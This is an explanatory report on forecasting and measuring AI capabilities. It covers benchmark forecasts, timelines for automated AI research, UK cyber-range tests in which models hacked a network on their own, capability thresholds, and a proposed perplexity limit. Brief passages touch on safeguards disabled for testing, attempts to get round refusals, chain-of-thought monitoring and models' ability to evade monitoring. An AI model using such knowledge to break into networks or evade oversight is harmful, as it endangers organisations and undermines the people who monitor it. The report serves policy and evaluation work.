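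Revenue was the biggest miss, and an outdated nowcast explains about half of it. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct baseline. The old baseline made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.36, and underestimating growth made it too low by another factor of 1.40.

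Forecasters also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Many had doubted that models could give novices meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. A raised rating is weaker evidence of ability than a benchmark score, though, because a company can raise it as a precaution.

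Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than other forecasters did, but they were not significantly more accurate. Their long-term expectations seem to have helped little in predicting results a year ahead.

### Testing forecasting methods on old data

Pimpale and colleagues, some of them at the safety lab Apollo Research, published a backtest of six forecasting methods in February 2025. They fitted each method to the older of 38 models and predicted the newer models' scores on six benchmarks. Each method used either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Some methods predicted the score directly, while others first estimated the model's general ability and converted that to a score with an S-shaped curve.

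| How the method gets to a score | Typical error from release date | Typical error from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 12.5 points | 11.9 points |
| Through a summary of the model's other benchmark scores | 8.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Through an Elo rating based on users' votes | 9.5 points | 19.7 points |

A model's release date is a proxy for both larger training runs and better algorithms, which may be why the best two methods used it. Some of the test periods were as short as two months, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

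Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to make real forecasts for January 2026. These can be compared with the survey:

| Benchmark | Curve-based forecast | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The curves did about as well as the people on the first two benchmarks and much worse on RE-Bench. One likely reason is that Pimpale and colleagues had RE-Bench results only from METR, which had not put much effort into getting the best out of the models, so their curve started too low. They had also fitted the curve almost entirely to models from before reasoning training, and warned that this might make it too conservative.

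The SWE-bench forecasts show how much elicitation matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with a simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. The forecast score for January 2026 was 54% based on simple scaffolds, compared with 87% based on the best ones, and the forecast date for reaching 90% was January 2028 rather than March 2026. The models were the same, so the difference of almost two years came from how testers ran them.

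### How the AI Futures Project turns measurements into dates

The AI Futures Project uses measurements of present models to forecast milestones that may be years away. One is the *Automated Coder*, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's model originally estimated this milestone's date from METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added methods based on revenue and on uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

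The authors give uplift the most weight. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means no help at all:

months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1)/(present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The result depends heavily on the present uplift. A value of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower limit based on METR's trials with developers, gives 44 months, while the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in April gives 13.

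The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One forecasting method extends that relationship to the revenue expected of a company with an Automated Coder. This requires a guess about an economy that doesn't exist yet, and revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company can sell. The time-horizon method has a similar weakness, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

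The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later and then earlier within a year. *AI Futures Model*, its December 2025 update, put full coding automation about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

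For a distant milestone, the growth rate matters more than the starting point. Lengthening an 80% horizon from one hour to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings. That is 60 months at 5.5 months per doubling, or 44 months at four. Starting at two hours instead would save only one doubling.

The largest change came in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. METR's estimates imply that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a factor that high by November was below 4% under even the most aggressive version of the project's model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without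 AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The group also sees a 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028.

Their methods give quite different dates from much the same evidence. Extending the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line points to July or September 2027, while extending the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report points to mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the full model that match METR's finding gives a median of February 2027. But the model had given that finding a very low probability, so something in it may be wrong, which could make its other predictions wrong too.

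The project also compares actual progress with *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. By August the project's range was 70–90%. Naam compared the scenario with companies' internal records and found a much larger gap. At 80% success, the scenario's horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027* therefore looks nearly on schedule or far ahead of reality, depending on the measure of present ability.

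### Erdil's argument about tasks AI cannot do yet

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that present ability is a poor guide to AI's future beyond a few years, because much of AI's future value will come from tasks it cannot do at all yet. Forecasters tend to imagine better versions of today's systems instead. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do included none of the abilities that stood out in 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions about a text.

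Erdil's main target is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise US economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation goes roughly like this:

- Language models could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages.
- Automating would be worth the cost for 23% of those, which leaves 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of all tasks.
- AI would cut labour costs on these tasks by 30%. Labour is about half their total cost, so the total cost would fall by 15%.
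- A 15% lower cost means a productivity gain of 1/0.85 − 1 = 17.6%.
- The effect on the whole economy is 4.6% × 17.6%, or about 0.8%.

Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for a technology that amounts to better language models. But he objects that the inputs describe what AI can do now, and several of them could rise together. If AI could affect 60% of tasks, automation were profitable for 60% of those, and labour costs fell by 60%, the same calculation would give about 15%. These figures are invented, but they show how much the result depends on assuming that AI's abilities stay fixed.

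For tasks that AI cannot do yet, Erdil suggests starting from the human brain, which proves that they are possible. He estimates that AI developers already have enough computing power and data to match a brain on most tasks, so they lack only a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 arithmetic operations. If developers have used up to 10^30 so far, 15 powers of ten remain. Erdil expects the developers' total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the 15. If the right algorithm is equally likely to be found within each of the 15, that gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then adds that the true figure should be significantly higher because AI developers have advantages that evolution lacked.

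Erdil concedes that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do with minimal competence. The 2025 survey supports this, since models already had some success on all five benchmarks and the median forecasts were mostly close. FrontierMath tests both parts of his argument unusually directly. When the best score was 2%, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% too low. After OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, the median rose and was about 10% too high.

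In 2026 extrapolation did worse, even on tasks that models had partly mastered. Epoch AI measured o3 at 18.7% on FrontierMath, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. If the odds of success had kept growing at that rate, the score would have reached about 60% by September 2026. It reached 94%, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In August 2025, Todd had forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. Most forecasters on the same panel expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

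Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores too literally. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be closer to a good score than it seems.

The strongest support for Erdil comes from AI solving math problems of a kind it had never solved before. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and in November Aaronson reported that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given such a result a 7%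 chance by the end of 2027, partly because he thought finding new ideas might be much harder than solving difficult problems with known answers.

Erdil had also suggested that AI might master scientific reasoning before physical skills, because evolution has not given people especially efficient algorithms for science. The mathematical results fit that view. But comparisons with the brain have not produced reliable dates either. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* discusses a well-known forecast by Cotra, which estimated the computing power AI would need partly from comparisons with biology and gave a median date of 2053 for human-level AI. A 2023 revision by the researcher Tom Davidson moved that date to 2043, which the article says now feels late. Forecasters who look beyond present abilities can still underestimate the pace of progress.

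### What a nowcast can add to a forecast

A nowcast can settle some disputes immediately. In July 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid AI progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". The proofs of 2026 settled that dispute, and no one had to agree on a trend first.

Measuring present ability can also give early warning, because models usually succeed at a task occasionally before they do so reliably. For example, a model with a 12-hour horizon might complete 23% of 48-hour tasks. Two more doublings of the horizon would raise that rate to 50%, which would take about seven months at the faster doubling time and 14 at the slower. A company worried about a dangerous ability could prepare while the success rate is still low. This works only if testers have tasks hard enough to distinguish a 23% success rate from zero,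 and if they elicit the model's full ability.

A new training method can improve models' abilities with almost no warning. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 25% within a month or so of the benchmark's release because OpenAI had trained a new kind of reasoning model. More careful testing of older models would not have shown that this jump was coming.

A nowcast also doesn't show which bottlenecks lie ahead. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic has sped up but disputes the conclusions drawn from that. An AI that surpasses people at AI research may still lack the data it needs to surpass them at medicine or management, and METR's study did not examine that step. Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic has probably increased the computing power it uses for experiments faster than before. If that power grew at twice its usual rate, overall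 progress would be 1.24 times as fast under one model of AI research, even with no additional help from AI.

How much AI currently speeds up researchers' work is disputed. Tadepalli had earlier explained most of the acceleration by assuming that AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast. Under the same model, a sevenfold speed-up implies that Anthropic would be better off losing 98% of its researchers than losing its best AI models. OpenAI's researchers were asked how much headcount or computing power they would trade for frontier AI, and their answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Those answers were hypothetical and therefore inconclusive, and Tadepalli thinks the true figure is higher. A forecast that starts from a sevenfold speed-up will reach full automation much sooner than one that starts from 1.3.

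Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while Lifland and colleagues consider it likely. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift such dates a lot, and current measurements are not precise enough to rule out either view. Mowshowitz concludes that a sensible plan has to work whether the milestone arrives in 2027 or later.

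## How labs and governments use the information

AI companies use capability tests to decide which safeguards a new model needs before they release it. Governments use the tests to warn the public and to decide how closely to watch the companies. A British test of two OpenAI models, published on 1 December 2026, was useful to both groups.

### From a test network to a risk rating

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks called *cyber ranges* and tests whether AI models can break into them. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimated that the range's 32 steps would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished all of them in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

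AISI built a weak path into its earlier ranges for models to find. Its new range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in, so a model has to find a weakness that the designers missed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

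AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every run they completed:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs rule out a success rate below 78% under the same conditions, at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/12) = 0.78). The success rates no longer distinguish the two Astra models, but the newer one was nearly three times as fast and cost about 40% as much.

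The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with attacks, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

Switching off the safeguards makes sense in a test of ability, because some attackers will find a way round them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a result obtained without safeguards does not show what an ordinary user could do with the public version. The test also had no defenders, so it is a limited guide to attacks on real companies, where a median run of 15 hours would give a security team plenty of time to notice an intruder.

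The effect of the setup error is harder to judge, because it may have saved the models work they would have managed anyway or got them past the hardest part. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so if it had the same advantage, the error did not make the range easy. AISI could settle this by correcting the setup and rerunning the models, which would be cheap at $168 a run.

A pass-or-fail range can also exaggerate the difference between two models. Irregular, a security company working with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 cybersecurity challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. That is a large improvement, but much smaller than the jump from no successes to 11 out of 11 on the range.

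AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework listed two ways for a model to reach that level. One was to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing this, but it is only one network and nobody was defending it. The same version of the framework required safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release.

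OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating at its launch in mid-November, so AISI's report supported an existing decision. The NCSC used the result to tell organisations to reassess their resilience. That advice doesn't depend on the exact success rate, because better security would still be worthwhile if the models needed twice as many attempts.

### Capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a company says it will take extra precautions. The company defines the threshold in advance, which makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result.

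Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the job of the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons.

In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November it concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

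These judgements affect who can use which models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

A verdict can also change because the threshold has moved. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, and a fifth, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. The May version changed the definition of the CB-2 threshold. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a third-party tracker of company policies, says the old wording covered models that could help moderately resourced teams that had expert support. The new wording requires a model that could substitute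 for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

A model that let a competent team finish a two-year project in one year, but was never as good as the best specialists, might well have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and the new version may describe more precisely the danger the company worries about. But anyone comparing Anthropic's verdicts from before and after May has to check whether any difference is due to a change in the model or to the new definition.

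### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

A tester needs only one clear success to show that a model has a dangerous ability. Ruling the ability out requires a task that any dangerous model could do. A model that fails this task, despite serious efforts to get its best performance, is probably not dangerous. A model that passes may or may not be dangerous, because the task is easier than the dangerous activity itself.

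This kind of test stops working once harmless models can pass it too. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass a certain test 99% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Share of harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4% | 45% |
| 95% | 5% | 21% |

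If 30% of harmless models pass the test, the result is informative whether the new model passes or fails. But if 95% of them pass, the new model will almost certainly pass too, and the company's estimate of the risk ends up at 21%, almost where it started. A saturated test therefore can't rule out the danger, and passing it is very little evidence that the danger exists.

A harder test only partly solves the problem, because a dangerous model might fail it. If dangerous models passed the harder test half the time and harmless ones 5% of the time, a failure would lower the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 12%. A failure on the easier test, before it became saturated, would have lowered that chance to 0.4%.

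Hard tests also take a long time to build. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and at the reported pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons grow 2.6-fold in that time (2^(5/3.6)). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

### Trials, surveys and precaution

Trials with people measure the danger more directly, because they show what someone can do with a model's help. But they need many participants when few people succeed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate, the novice biology trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part. By the time researchers had recruited and trained them, the models would probably be out of date.

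The higher threshold is harder still to test this way. No one can ethically ask a team to develop a new biological weapon, and there are few world-leading specialists to compare a model with. Researchers can set harmless tasks instead, but then they have to argue that those tasks need similar skills.

Expert surveys are much quicker, and experts can consider abilities that no test covers. Outside experts have less of a stake in the answer than the employees Anthropic surveyed, but they usually know the newest model less well. A survey is probably more useful for finding where experts disagree, and therefore what to test next, than for ruling out a catastrophe based on the majority's opinion.

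The remaining option is to add safeguards as a precaution because nobody can rule the danger out. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had decided whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. This approach lets a developer act without a confident verdict, but the safeguards burden legitimate users.

Suppose a model receives a million biology questions, 100 of them from someone with dangerous intentions. A filter that blocks 95% of those and 2% of the rest will stop 95 dangerous questions and about 20,000 harmless ones. The filter is right about 98% of the time, but more than 99% of the questions it blocks are harmless. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce such false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It continued to block work such as virology and toxicology,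 which can serve both medicine and weapons.

At higher thresholds, precaution could mean withholding a model or stopping its training. A company then has a much stronger motive to decide that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, just when its tests are least able to confirm this. That is a good reason to involve someone outside the company.

### What governments monitor

In 2021, before any country had an AI safety institute, Jess Whittlestone and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments should themselves measure AI's abilities and its effects on society. They said that AI was advancing faster than governments could make rules for it, and that officials who could not measure it would have to rely on what companies told them. They suggested starting with small pilot projects.

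AISI now does part of what they proposed. It can test some models before release and with safeguards switched off, which outsiders usually can't do, but this depends on companies' cooperation. So far it has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI models, and it expects to test other companies' models later.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also tests models for national security risks. It sometimes compares American and foreign models. In autumn 2025 it reported that the best model from the Chinese company DeepSeek trailed the best American ones on nearly every test, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a government can test them without asking for access.

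A US executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to models up to 30 days before their release. The order states that it imposes no licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis published by Lawfare in October describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what requirements a model has to meet.

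Thirty days of early access is enough time to run a test but not to develop one. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in four days, from 10 to 13 November, using a range that had taken five months to build. Early access is therefore useful mainly to governments that already have tests hard enough for the next model.

The European Union's AI Act places extra legal obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it links to *high-impact capabilities*, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Applying this definition requires a nowcast, since regulators have to know what the most advanced models can do.

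To make the definition workable, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. A developer can calculate this number before any testing, and it doesn't depend on how well a tester runs the model. But the number is a crude guide to ability. GPT-4 probably exceeded the threshold in 2023, and better algorithms keep increasing what developers can achieve below it. The European Commission can therefore also designate models on other grounds, including benchmark results, and a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

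A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the condition. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act lets the Commission fine developers from August 2026. It is still hard to decide which tests are good enough for the required evaluation.

### One number for slowing development

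In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that AI companies could use to decide when to slow down. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

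loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, and a lower loss means better predictions. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems at around 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). This means the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% (e^−0.99) to 47% (e^−0.76).

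Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross the first until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of such a milestone is a successor to *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

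Unlike a benchmark, perplexity needs no answer key or human judge, and it shows small improvements that a pass-or-fail test would miss. It also measures a model before *post-training*, the stage in which developers use methods such as reinforcement learning to turn it into a useful assistant. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of text it tested on is small.

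On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. The biggest is that loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists several of Kaplan's examples:

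| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Perplexity would also have failed to reflect most of OpenAI's progress for years. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

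A limit could also shift effort towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be a more dangerous path. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behaved the same way, a limit would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially if companies moved all their effort to methods the limit doesn't restrict.

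Average losses are also hard to compare between companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model would appear to have reached Pachocki's window of transformative abilities, although it predicts the passage no better than the first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are not hard. But each company also tests on its own private code, so a fair comparison would need a common text that none of them had trained on.

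Kaplan also argues that companies could change the measured loss by altering the training mix or the format of the test. Developers now want a low loss because it means a better model, but under a cap they would want to report a high one. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman suggests that a developer could easily raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thinks most other measures would be even easier to game.

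These objections are much stronger against using perplexity alone than against using it as one of several alarms, which Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows for. A low loss can be a good reason for extra precautions, but a model with a high loss isn't necessarily safe, because post-training may have made it far more capable. Kaplan wants to track overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and suggests placing outside evaluators inside companies. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays on the subject do not mention outside checks.

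The companies may have little time to agree. At the pace Cotra and Denain found, a model's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI already has an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra.
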